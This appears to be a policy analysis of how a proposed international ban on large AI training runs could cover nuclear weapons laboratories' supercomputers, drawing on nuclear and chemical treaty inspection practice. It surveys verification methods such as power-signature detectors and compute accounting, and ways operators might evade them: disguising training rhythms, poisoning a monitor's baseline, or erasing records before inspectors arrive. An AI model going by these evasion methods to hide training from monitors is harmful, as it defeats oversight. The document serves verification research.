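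Article X protects people who report violations, including public officials. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them and bars governments from prosecuting them for reporting. Other members must offer them asylum. These protections could help at a weapons site, where outsiders see little and engineers would quickly notice a long training run. They would also require each government to make an exception to its secrecy laws for the people who know most about its nuclear weapons, and Russia's security services would be especially unlikely to respect that exception.

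### Two councils, and who would consent

The drafts differ most in who would run the agreement.

| | Tentative draft, September 2025 | Revised draft, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 seats: five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected | The United States and China at first |
| Vote for a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Training runs above 10^22 operations, within the limits | A new agency reviews them, and 30 days' silence normally counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must approve them on site |
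| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it unless it finds a violation | The technical body passes it to the United States and China |
| Remote deactivation of chips | Not mentioned | Listed as an option |

Under the tentative draft, France, Britain and Russia, as permanent members of the Security Council, would have permanent seats on a 15-member body, each with a vote but no veto. Eight of the body's members could order a challenge inspection of Sarov, and Russia would have 24 hours to open the site. Russia's main protection would be the right to approve individual inspectors, which it could use to delay the inspection or keep out people it distrusted.

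India would have no permanent seat, but it could compete for one of the ten elected two-year seats. India has long objected to nuclear rules that give five recognised powers special status, and the tentative draft would give the same five countries special status in AI. India's government would probably ask for a permanent seat as a condition of joining, and it would have a good case, since India has a large technology industry and more people than any other country.

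The November draft gives France, Britain, Russia and India no seat on its council. The council may invite other members to its discussions, but they would have no vote. The United States and China could also amend the agreement by themselves, and their amendments would take effect for every member.

Having no seat would hurt some of the four states more than others. Britain could expect the United States to block a Chinese request to inspect Aldermaston, because the site holds American warhead information. Russia might hope for similar help from China but could rely on it less. France, which has spent decades making its nuclear force independent of the United States, would have to depend on American goodwill. Of the four, India would probably find the November draft hardest to accept, because China could veto any exceptions India asked for, and the two countries fought a war in 1962 and still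 dispute their border.

Scher and colleagues understand that powerful states, particularly the permanent members of the UN Security Council, will join only if it suits their interests. They leave open who else might join the agreement's own council. But MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of the November draft, describes that council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China, which would do little to encourage France, Britain, Russia and India to sign.

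The best reason for these countries to join the agreement is access to chips. Under Article VI, members could normally buy AI chips from each other but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. France has used American processors in every weapons computer so far, so it could not easily build a successor to EXA1 outside the agreement. Russia lost legal access to advanced chips in 2022, so membership might improve its access if the United States agreed to relax its separate sanctions.

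In return, Russia would have to accept Article VIII's restrictions on research into better AI chips and ways of making them. These restrictions would probably cover Sarov's optical processors and might also cover its planned machine for etching silicon wafers. Russia would then depend on foreign suppliers that it is trying to replace.

### Whether to exempt weapons computers

The case for an exemption is that inspecting these machines would be risky and achieve little. Even EXA1-HE has less than 0.02 per cent of the world's AI computing. Inspectors who examined its workloads might learn how France designs warheads, and could pass that knowledge on to states that have no warheads. Nuclear-armed governments might also refuse to sign an agreement that covered these computers, and their absence could do more harm than leaving a few thousand chips unchecked.

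Scher and colleagues reject a version of the argument about small shares when they discuss whether to track old chips. They argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This is right for an agreement with a fixed limit on training, because a machine that can exceed the limit is no safer when much larger machines exist elsewhere.

How much capacity an agreement can safely exempt depends on where it sets the limit. The November draft sets its ban at 10^24 operations, which a machine of 80 H100-equivalents could reach within a year, so it could safely exempt only machines well below that size. Vulcan and the 2011 Sarov machine would qualify, and BARC's Atulya probably would too, but EXA1-HE is more than thirty times too large. A limit of 10^26 would raise the threshold to about 8,000 H100-equivalents. EXA1-HE could then be exempted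 with fairly little risk, but a successor with an exaflop of FP64 could not.

Better training methods would shrink any safe exemption over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, EXA1-HE could train models that would take more than 200,000 H100s to train in the same time today. The draft would restrict research to prevent this, but the restriction would be hard to enforce inside a weapons laboratory.

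An exemption would also have to apply to the American and Chinese weapons programs, which cannot be excused on the grounds of small size. America's El Capitan has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly equal to an H100 in FP16. At 40 per cent of peak, it could perform 10^24 operations in 16 hours and 10^26 in about two months. China would be foolish to accept an agreement that left such a machine unchecked, and the United States would presumably object to leaving comparable Chinese machines unchecked. France and Britain could ask for an exemption limited to smaller programs, but the larger powers would then have to accept checks on their weapons computers from which the smaller programs were exempt.

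Governments would also be tempted to use an exempt site for other work, including training forbidden AI models. Weapons laboratories already have guards, cleared staff and a reason to refuse visitors, and some have spare electricity. Even a laboratory that had shown no interest in large AI models before would therefore be well suited to training one. Unless the exemption capped the computer's size, it would cover whatever the government installed there later, and other governments could not confirm that the owner was respecting a cap without some form of inspection.

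The better approach is to include the computers in the agreement but exempt their weapons calculations from disclosure. Governments would declare each machine's size and location. Machines too small to reach the training limit within a year would need little more than an occasional check that they had not been expanded. For machines like EXA1-HE, governments would need a way to show that no large model had been trained, without revealing what had been calculated. Article VII(5) leaves room for such an arrangement, but Article IV would need a similar clause for training data. The four states would also want a say in who carried out the checks.

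## How nuclear and chemical treaties treat military sites in these countries

The four states have dealt with international inspectors for decades, though hardly ever at their weapons laboratories. Nuclear agreements exclude military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers every site, including Sarov and Aldermaston, but lets the host country hide anything unrelated to chemical weapons. An AI agreement could copy either approach, but the Convention's suits it better.

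### Voluntary offers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, including France, Britain and Russia, keep their weapons. All other members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material. Some of these members complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so the nuclear-weapon states made voluntary-offer agreements. Under these agreements, each nuclear-weapon state lists the civil facilities it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect.

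Britain's agreement came into force in August 1978, France's in September 1981 and the Soviet Union's in 1985. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1977)519* (1977) record that France wanted a text that reflected its special situation as a military nuclear power. Britain needed a new agreement when it left Euratom, the European nuclear community. That agreement, which the IAEA has published, still refers to "exclusions for national security reasons only".

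The IAEA doesn't publish the number of inspections in each of these countries, but its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a restricted document that later appeared on a law blog, gives the full 2019 figures.

| State | Facilities offered or listed | Facilities inspected | Inspections | Person-days of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 17 | 3 | 23 | 110 |
| Britain | 61 | 3 | 43 | 200 |
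| Russia | 23 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| India | 14 | 13 | 54 | 313 |

France, Britain and Russia together offered 101 facilities for IAEA inspection, and inspectors visited seven. They spent 314 person-days there, compared with 1,103 in Iran. India has a different kind of agreement, under which the IAEA inspects nearly every facility India has listed.

The pattern has changed little since. Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly report on nuclear disarmament still lists 17 French facilities as eligible for safeguards, the IAEA's term for its inspections and accounting, in 2024. Inspectors made ten visits to three of them: the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and a fuel factory at Marcoule. They carried out 37 inspections in Britain. In Russia, only one site, a storage facility, was under safeguards.

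These inspections were never meant to show that a nuclear-weapon state keeps its civil material out of warheads. The British government told Parliament that its 1978 agreement did not aim to give other governments that assurance (Hansard, 1983). Clause 14 let Britain withdraw material for national security reasons if it notified the inspectors. France, Britain and Russia made no such withdrawals from the inspected facilities in 2022, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024). Each year the IAEA concludes that the material it checked either stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements permit.

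Such a loose system makes sense for a treaty that lets these states have nuclear weapons. France would not break the Non-Proliferation Treaty by moving its own plutonium from a civil store into a warhead, so other governments gain little by paying inspectors to rule this out. A ban on large AI training runs would be different because it would apply to weapons laboratories too. Under a voluntary offer, Britain could invite inspectors to Isambard-AI in Bristol but exclude Aldermaston, so they would be checking a machine that Britain had little reason to misuse.

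### Euratom's defence exclusion

Inspectors from Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, also work in France. They have much wider access than the IAEA's inspectors, covering every French facility that holds civil nuclear material. They check that owners use the material as declared, and the declared use can be military.

Under Article 84 of the Euratom treaty, inspections may not extend to material for defence needs once a state has begun to process it specially for that purpose, or once it is held in a military establishment under an operational plan. On paper, this is narrower than an exemption for all material with a military owner. Uranium that France might one day use in a warhead stays subject to inspection until it meets one of these conditions.

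The EU's Court of Justice later read the exclusion more broadly. In April 2005 it ruled that the Euratom treaty as a whole does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy. The Commission had wanted information about the disposal of radioactive waste from a small reactor that the Royal Navy had used for training in Greenwich. Euratom's detailed rules let the Commission and a government agree on special arrangements for sites that may switch to defence work.

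A rule like Article 84 would be more useful for chips than a voluntary offer. Inspectors could count accelerators from the factory at Angers until they entered the weapons computing centre, and count them again when they came out as scrap. They would know how many chips France had inside without seeing the work done there, but they could not tell whether those chips were simulating plutonium or training a language model.

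Britain no longer has Euratom inspectors. Its own Office for Nuclear Regulation took over the accounting for civil nuclear material.

### India's separation plan

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it never joined. Most countries with nuclear industries therefore refused to sell it reactors or fuel. In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed that India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civil ones to IAEA inspection, while the United States would work to end the restrictions on nuclear trade with India.

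In March 2006, India published its plan to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities. India itself would decide how to classify each facility, based mainly on whether inspections would harm national security. A facility that did no military work could still be classified as military if it was "located in a larger hub of strategic significance".

India had 22 power reactors in operation or under construction, not counting its experimental fast breeders, and put 14 of them on the civil list. Six of the 14 were already under safeguards or due to be, because foreign suppliers had insisted, so the plan extended safeguards to eight more. The two breeder reactors at Kalpakkam, which can make plutonium well suited to weapons, stayed on the military side.

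The Bhabha centre also stayed closed to inspectors, including its laboratories, its plutonium-producing Dhruva reactor and all its medical and agricultural research. India instead made two concessions involving sensitive foreign-supplied items at the site. It promised to close CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied reactor that had made the plutonium for the 1974 test, and did so at the end of 2010. It also promised to move the French-supplied fuel of another reactor, Apsara, to a place where inspectors could see it.

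The plan also named nine research institutes as civil but irrelevant to safeguards, because they held no nuclear material worth inspecting. One was the Institute for Plasma Research, which now has a GPU system several times larger than any BARC is known to own. An AI agreement would have to draw up its list from scratch, since nuclear safeguards can leave out sites that are very important for computing.

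The IAEA's board approved an agreement with India in August 2008, and it came into force in May 2009. India added its reactors in stages until 2014. The IAEA's list for 2023 has 11 entries for Indian power reactors, most of them for two-unit stations, and they cover 22 reactors, including those under construction. India has therefore kept adding reactors to the civil side, as it must when the reactor or its fuel comes from abroad.

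Unlike Britain, India can't take a listed reactor back for military use. Safeguards continue until the reactor is no longer usable for nuclear work. But the agreement's preamble mentions unspecified "corrective measures" that India may take if foreign fuel supplies stop, and critics feared that India could use this provision to remove reactors from safeguards.

The strongest criticism was that importing fuel for civil reactors would let India save its own uranium for bombs. India had too little domestic uranium for both its power stations and its weapons program. K. Subrahmanyam, an influential Indian strategist, had recommended this approach in December 2005, when he urged the government to classify as many power reactors as possible as civil. In 2006 the physicists Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana estimated that the larger Kalpakkam breeder alone could make about 130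 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 20 warheads. Their estimate assumed the reactor would work as planned. In October 2025 the reactor was still waiting for its fuel.

Some Indian nuclear scientists also objected, arguing that a fixed division would raise costs and restrict a program whose civil and military parts had always shared people and equipment. Anil Kakodkar, then head of the Department of Atomic Energy, insisted publicly in early 2006 that the breeder reactors stay off the civilian list, and the government followed his advice.

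The plan won India an exception in September 2008 from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports. The plan did much less to restrain India's weapons program, which kept every facility it needed.

### A separation plan for computers

India might well accept a similar exchange for AI, in which it would get access to chips and allow inspections of its civil machines. France, Britain and Russia could also draw up lists of their civil machines. Britain's list would be the easiest to draw up because AWE shares no site with a large civil computer.

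Separating civilian from military facilities works tolerably well for reactors because they are hard to convert unnoticed. Fuel stays in a power reactor for months or years, and the plutonium it produces can't be used in a weapon until the spent fuel goes to a reprocessing plant. Inspectors can count the fuel, seal containers and leave cameras over the storage pond. A supercomputer, by contrast, can switch from weather forecasting to training a language model within an hour. The machine looks the same afterwards, and the finished model fits on a disk.

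Computers would need far more frequent inspections than nuclear plants usually get. Inspectors made ten visits to three French plants in 2024, an average of one visit per plant about every 109 days. In that time EXA1-HE could perform 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in MIRI's November draft. A civil machine of the same size could do this too, so even the computers on the civil list would need continuous monitoring.

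India's plan offered to put a reprocessing plant at Tarapur under safeguards in "campaign" mode, meaning that inspectors would be present only while the plant handled fuel from inspected reactors. The IAEA's 2023 list has no Indian reprocessing plant, so India does not seem to have used the arrangement that year. The arrangement would fail for computers because an inspector who watched a machine only during its declared civil hours would miss a forbidden training run at other times.

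Mixed sites are another problem. A rule like India's on strategic hubs, or any other exemption for military sites, could exempt Alice Recoque. Classifying each machine separately would prevent that, but some machines, perhaps including BARC's, do both military and civilian work. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a single cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence and the military. An inspector who checked its chips, network traffic and workloads could learn which facilities support national security and how quickly a state could assemble more computing.

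The criticism that imported uranium frees India's own uranium for weapons applies less strongly to computers. Foreign chips for India's civil institutes could take over BARC's civil calculations and leave Atulya free for weapons work. But India has no domestic supply of accelerators that imports could free for military use. If exporters recorded every sale, other governments could estimate how many accelerators India has in civil and military use combined, excluding smuggled chips.

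A separation plan would therefore be most useful as a limit on the number of chips on the military side. In a similar system for nuclear material, each facility files a list of its material by type, quantity, form and location, and the IAEA compares it with what inspectors find. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) proposes confidential inventories of chips, memory and network equipment on the same pattern. She rates their feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand them. A cap on chips alone would not be enough for France, because EXA1-HE is already too large to leave unchecked.

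### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for everyone, so it can't exempt military sites without defeating its purpose. The same would be true of an agreement to ban certain AI training runs. All four states have belonged to the convention since 1997, the year it came into force. Russia and India declared stocks of chemical weapons, and international inspectors worked at their military depots until India finished destroying its stock in 2009 and Russia in 2017.

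The convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. Its main protection against a malicious request is the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspecting body in The Hague. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three quarters of its 41 members to agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. By contrast, both MIRI drafts would require a vote in favour before an inspection could begin.

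The inspected state must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. After the team lands, the state has up to 36 hours to take it to the edge of the site, and the two sides can argue over the exact boundary for up to another 72 hours. Inspectors must be inside within 108 hours of landing. They may stay for 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

A host that used all the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows could keep inspectors out for five days after the first notice. This delay is probably acceptable for chemical weapons, because traces of nerve agents and their breakdown products can remain in soil and equipment for a long time. The convention also requires the host to record vehicles leaving the site, starting 12 hours after the inspectors land. Inspectors can check these vehicles, but they can't search departing people or private cars.

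Five days would be ample time to hide a training run. Staff could copy the model to a disk, take it home and overwrite the machine's records. They could not easily remove the 28 racks of EXA1-HE, so inspectors could still count the chips. To find out what the chips had done, the inspectors would need records that were outside the laboratory's control before anyone requested the inspection. Daley also argues that finding a forbidden run after somebody has copied the model provides information but no warning.

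### Managed access

Managed access makes the convention tolerable for military sites. The host must allow the greatest degree of access it can, but may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The convention's annex gives examples:

- The host may remove papers from offices and cover displays and equipment.
- Chemical analysis may be limited to whether banned chemicals or their breakdown products are present.
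- Inspectors may choose a few buildings at random instead of entering all of them.
- In exceptional cases, only one or two members of the team may enter a particular area.

A host that denies inspectors access to something must make every reasonable effort to address their concern in another way. If AWE refused to let an OPCW team open a container at Aldermaston, it might let them weigh the container or sample its surface. Because the inspectors have a narrow question to answer, they can usually do so without uncovering a warhead part.

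The same annex expressly allows hosts to shroud computer systems and log them off. This is sensible when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but an AI inspector would need to examine the computer itself. Most of the convention's methods would still help with other parts of the visit. AWE could cover the screens and clear the desks while inspectors counted racks, read serial numbers and followed the network cables. The workload is harder to protect, because it contains the secrets and is also what the inspectors need to ask about. A chemical test can detect one substance in a sample and ignore the rest, so an equivalent test for a computer would have to recognise AI training and reveal nothing else about a job.

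### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

As of 2026, no challenge inspection appears to have taken place in the convention's 29 years. The OPCW has held practice inspections and keeps a team ready.

A government that requests an inspection publicly accuses another state, and it may have to reveal secret intelligence to support the accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, because the intelligence was wrong or the accused state cleaned up in time, that state can claim to have proved its innocence. It can also demand an inspection in return. Governments have usually preferred to ask written questions or invite the OPCW to collect evidence on their own territory.

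After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, was poisoned in Salisbury in March 2018, British officials blamed Russia and named a laboratory at Shikhany, on the Volga, as a place where the Soviet Union had developed such poisons. Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples from Salisbury but did not request an inspection of Shikhany. It already had strong evidence of the attack and of the chemical used, and an inspection would probably have found little after the delays involved.

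Governments might request even fewer inspections under an AI agreement, because a secret training run, unlike a chemical attack, leaves no victims and may produce no visible event. A government that suspected a secret run at Sarov would probably have only intelligence reports or shipping records as evidence. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some violations, but nobody can measure how many.

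Inspections have been politically difficult even when everyone understood the technology. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify from a distance. Governments might also settle for an AI agreement that covered commercial data centres and left weapons computers for later.

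### What weapons states may show to foreigners

Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear-weapon states promise "not in any way to assist" a state without nuclear weapons in making or acquiring them. If France let a Brazilian or Japanese inspector read a warhead code, it would arguably break that promise, even if the inspector was only looking for AI training. An international agency normally recruits from many countries, so France would have to assume that anything it showed the agency could reach a state without nuclear weapons.

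The treaty doesn't define assistance. The number of chips in EXA1-HE would hardly count, since France has published nearly everything needed to calculate it. Total electricity use and running hours should be harmless too. Source code, input files and tables of how plutonium behaves under pressure would clearly count. Job records are less clear, because the memory and time a simulation uses could give clues about how a laboratory models a weapon. Governments would probably be cautious in such cases, and one that disliked inspections could use Article I as an excuse to refuse almost anything.

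Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts information less when the inspectors come from nuclear-weapon states. The inspectors in the November draft would come from the United States and China, which are both nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty would not prevent France from showing them warhead data. French secrecy laws would still forbid it, and France would have strong reasons to enforce them. An agency with staff from around the world would be politically fairer, but its inspectors would have to see less.

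India has nuclear weapons but doesn't count as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so France, Britain and Russia would have to treat an Indian inspector like one from Brazil or any other non-nuclear-weapon state. India never accepted the treaty's Article I, which bars nuclear-weapon states from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, but a 2005 Indian law prohibits helping others to acquire weapons of mass destruction.

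Britain and Norway found one way to practise inspections without breaking these rules. From 2007 their specialists studied how a state without nuclear weapons could help check that another state had dismantled a warhead. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed state and the British playing the inspectors. They used a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium. The Norwegians could see every part of the procedure because it involved no real weapon. Laboratories could test AI inspections in the same way, on a civil computer running made-up "secret" jobs, before anyone tried them on EXA1.

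### Two weapons programs in one building

Britain and France already share equipment for weapons physics. David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy signed a treaty on 2 November 2010 to build and run Epure, a joint X-ray facility at Valduc, in Burgundy, where the CEA's military applications directorate works with nuclear materials. The French laboratory uses Epure's results to check its simulation codes. A second centre, at Aldermaston, develops equipment for Epure. The program is called Teutates.

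In an Epure experiment, explosives compress an object that imitates part of a warhead but can't produce a nuclear explosion. Powerful X-ray machines photograph it in the last instants of the implosion. Its shape in the images reveals a good deal about the design, so neither France nor Britain wants the other to see all its results.

The two programs share the building and the X-ray machines, but each prepares and runs its own experiments and keeps its own data. The hosts necessarily learn some things about their guests, such as when and roughly how often they use the facility. Both governments evidently decided that the money saved by sharing was worth this disclosure. Article I doesn't prohibit the arrangement, since both countries are nuclear-weapon states.

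A supercomputer could be shared on similar terms. The owners would agree on which facts both could see, perhaps the hours each program used and the electricity it consumed. Each would bring its own storage and clear the machine's memory before handing it over. Computer centres already swap storage and clear memory to switch a machine between classified and unclassified work. Britain could then run warhead simulations on a French machine without leaving its files behind.

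Sharing a machine is easier than inspecting one, however. Britain doesn't have to convince France that its experiments at Valduc followed any rule, so the French can let the British team work unobserved. An AI inspector could accept the same privacy for simulation data, but would also need evidence that none of the hidden jobs had trained a large model. Wasil, Reed and colleagues note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that data centre inspections depend on the host's permission. A weapons laboratory is unlikely to give permission until someone can show that the evidence would not also expose its simulations.

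## Checking a secret computer for AI training without seeing its work

Inspectors already know where France, Britain, Russia and India design their warheads. They would need to find out whether a computer at one of these sites had trained a large AI model, without learning what else it had calculated.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement also covers undeclared data centres. They think intelligence services could probably locate sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. France's EXA1-HE, with about 2,700, falls between the two. France publishes its size, but a similar machine at Aldermaston or Sarov might escape notice from outside. Inspectors with access could check for such a machine by looking for its racks, but finding out what it had been used for would be much harder.

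### Counting and sealing chips

The simplest method is to count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the declared register, and install seals and cameras so that nobody can add or remove hardware unnoticed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could start doing this immediately if governments let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities.

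Counting EXA1-HE's chips would reveal almost nothing new, since anyone can work out from TOP500 that it has 2,688 superchips. It would also show little about whether the computer had been used for prohibited training, because those chips could run for 11 days and exceed the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations.

Counting processors is much more useful for a machine without accelerators. Once inspectors had confirmed that Britain's Vulcan was too small to matter for AI training, they would only have to come back occasionally. They would need to identify the processors as well as count them, because newer CPUs with matrix units are much faster at AI training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing chips with a known reference chip, or taking a chip apart layer by layer and scanning it.

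### Measuring power

A computer's total electricity use shows roughly how much computing it has done. A machine that drew very little power for a month could not have been training a large model. But a busy machine may draw similar amounts of power for simulation and for training, and Wasil and colleagues warn that site-wide energy readings give only coarse estimates of the operations performed.

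The pattern of power use is more informative. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for this rhythm in a facility's electricity meter readings. In simulated data, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings taken only twice a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Operators could try to disrupt the rhythm, but the program still detected training in 87 per cent of day-long tests of the most effective disguise, which required 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

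A meter on the whole site would not work well at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the hidden run made up 90 per cent of the facility's AI load, but a hidden run on EXA1-HE would make up only about a tenth of the power that EXA1-HE and Alice Recoque, the civil exascale machine on the same site, may draw together. Alice Recoque will also train AI models openly, and inspectors could not tell from the site's meter which machine had produced a training rhythm.

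Inspectors would need a meter on EXA1-HE's own power supply, and even then they might mistake simulation for training. Like training, a simulation alternates between calculating and exchanging data, so if each time step took about a second, the power readings could look much like those from a training run. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their program detects a regular schedule, not training itself. Their main tests compared training with inference, which means running trained models, but inference is not a weapons laboratory's main work.

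A probe on each chip gives a more detailed picture. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the program updated the model's parameters. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, and the final version of their detector still caught at least 98 per cent of the disguised runs.

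The researchers had no warhead codes to test, and a classifier can easily go wrong on work unlike its examples. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method that may suit a weapons laboratory better, because inspectors need no examples of forbidden training. They record the chip's current while the operator runs its permitted work, and a monitor later raises an alarm when the current looks different. On one H200 GPU, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, typically within three seconds.

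France could in principle run its weapons codes while inspectors recorded only the computer's electrical current. But the inspectors would have to trust that the laboratory was running only simulations at the time. Kimpson found that if an operator mixed training into the recordings, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal and miss it later. Reading the code during the recording would guard against this, but a weapons laboratory could not allow it.

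Incomplete recordings cause false alarms. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the monitor was in alarm 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. A weapons laboratory that introduced a new code might set off alarms until inspectors came back to record it.

With complete recordings, Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, EXA1-HE's 2,688 chips would produce about 300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run should set off hundreds at once, but Kimpson did not test a cluster. EXA1-HE's superchips are also not plug-in cards like the H200 in these experiments, so engineers would have to measure the current elsewhere, perhaps at the supply to each node.

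Detailed power readings could also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed the structure and parameters of neural networks from electrical and magnetic signals, and an expert might learn something about a weapons code in the same way. But Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, so inspectors could use a slower probe that records less.

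These experiments did not cover machines without accelerators. For an old CPU machine this hardly matters, because a count is enough.

### Watching the network

Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture this traffic for later checking. The device would probably record very little at a weapons laboratory, where the main computers are usually cut off from outside networks and staff can carry data in and out on disks.

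Traffic between chips would be more revealing, but in a weapons simulation it contains data about the simulated warhead. Inspectors could record how much data each chip sends and to which chips, without recording the data itself. Mesh simulations mostly exchange data between neighbouring parts of the mesh, whereas training usually combines results across large groups of chips after every step. This difference should help inspectors tell the two apart, although some physics codes also need data from the whole machine.

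Even these totals might let an expert estimate how finely the laboratory models a weapon, because the amount a chip sends depends on how many cells lie along the edge of its piece and how many quantities the code stores for each. France would probably insist on a device that analysed the traffic on site and reported only the conclusion. Baker and colleagues list the analysis of traffic between AI chips as an open research problem even for AI companies' clusters, whose code is far less sensitive.

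The same method would work on a CPU machine, but again inspectors would rarely need it.

### Making the machine worse at training

Inspectors could instead restrict the hardware so that it can't train large models efficiently. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the links between chips especially promising. In their example, groups of 128 chips have fast connections internally but only a slow connection to everything else. Such a setup can run a trained language model, but the connection is too slow to combine the results of training across groups. EXA1-HE would divide into 21 such groups.

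Another option is to bar low-precision arithmetic. The table assumes that training reaches 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed and that separate groups cannot work together.

| Restriction on EXA1-HE | Time to perform 10^24 operations | Effect on weapons simulations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 days | None |
| FP64 arithmetic only | 5 months | Small |
| Groups of 128 chips | 7½ months for one group | Severe |
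| Both | 9 years for one group | Severe |

Neither restriction alone would keep EXA1-HE below the limit for a year. The two together would, but France could not accept the restriction on links. A radiation calculation with a billion cells needs 80 terabytes of memory to store a single instant, which would fill the fast memory of more than 800 superchips. Under that restriction, it would have to run across at least seven groups joined by slow connections.

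The FP64 rule alone is more realistic. It would turn an 11-day training run into a five-month one, giving inspectors much more time to notice it. But both sides would have to trust whatever software or hardware enforced the rule, and the laboratory could not use low precision for any part of its physics. Some vendors now offer software that computes FP64 results from many low-precision operations. If France's next machine depended on that technique, the rule would greatly slow its simulations.

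On a machine like Vulcan, both restrictions would be pointless, because it is already too slow to train a large model.

### Asking the chips to report

AI chips already measure their own power use, temperature and activity. The laboratory controls the software that reads these measurements, so it could invent them or replay old ones. Inspectors could use the measurements as supporting evidence but could not rely on them alone.

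More secure chips might keep records that their owner can't alter. Scher and colleagues expect that chips reasonably secure against a capable state trying to cheat secretly will take two to five years to develop. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative in which a separate secure processor sits beside each AI chip. This processor could control the chip's connections or save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

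A memory snapshot from a weapons simulation might contain the temperature and density of every part of an exploding warhead. The secure processor could analyse the snapshot and report only whether the chip had been training a model. But France would then have to trust its warhead data to a device that foreign governments had helped to design. It might accept such a device on Alice Recoque, but is very unlikely to accept one on EXA1-HE. CPU machines would need a different version, which would not be worth developing for Vulcan.

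### Re-running declared work

Many plans for checking AI companies depend on repeating some of their work. The company declares what each chip did, and inspectors rerun samples of that work with the same code and data in a data centre that both sides trust. They then add up the verified work and check whether the remaining computing time was enough for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

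EXA1-HE's chips provide about 23.5 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10^24 operations would use about 700,000 of them, or 3 per cent, so to rule one out, inspectors would need a convincing explanation for 97 per cent of the machine's time. A limit of 10^25 operations would be easier to check, because inspectors could leave up to 30 per cent unexplained.

Most of that computing time presumably goes to weapons codes, which inspectors could not re-run because they would need the code and its inputs, including the warhead's shape and the properties of its materials. France could repeat the calculations itself and report that the results matched, but this would show only that it had run the same program twice. Inspectors would still have to read the program to know that it wasn't training a model. Britain might let American specialists read its programs under the 1958 agreement, but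 their report would do little to reassure China.

Weapons codes may also be hard to rerun with exactly the same results. Computers round off after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI companies can avoid this by running their models with whole numbers. But physics codes need 64-bit floating-point numbers (FP64), and in a turbulent simulation a tiny difference can grow until two runs no longer match.

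For non-AI work, Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner could use chips that are not specialised for AI, or that the two sides could develop a special test. France could move its weapons codes to EXA1-HF, the CPU part of EXA1, but they would then have only about a sixth of the whole machine's FP64 speed available.

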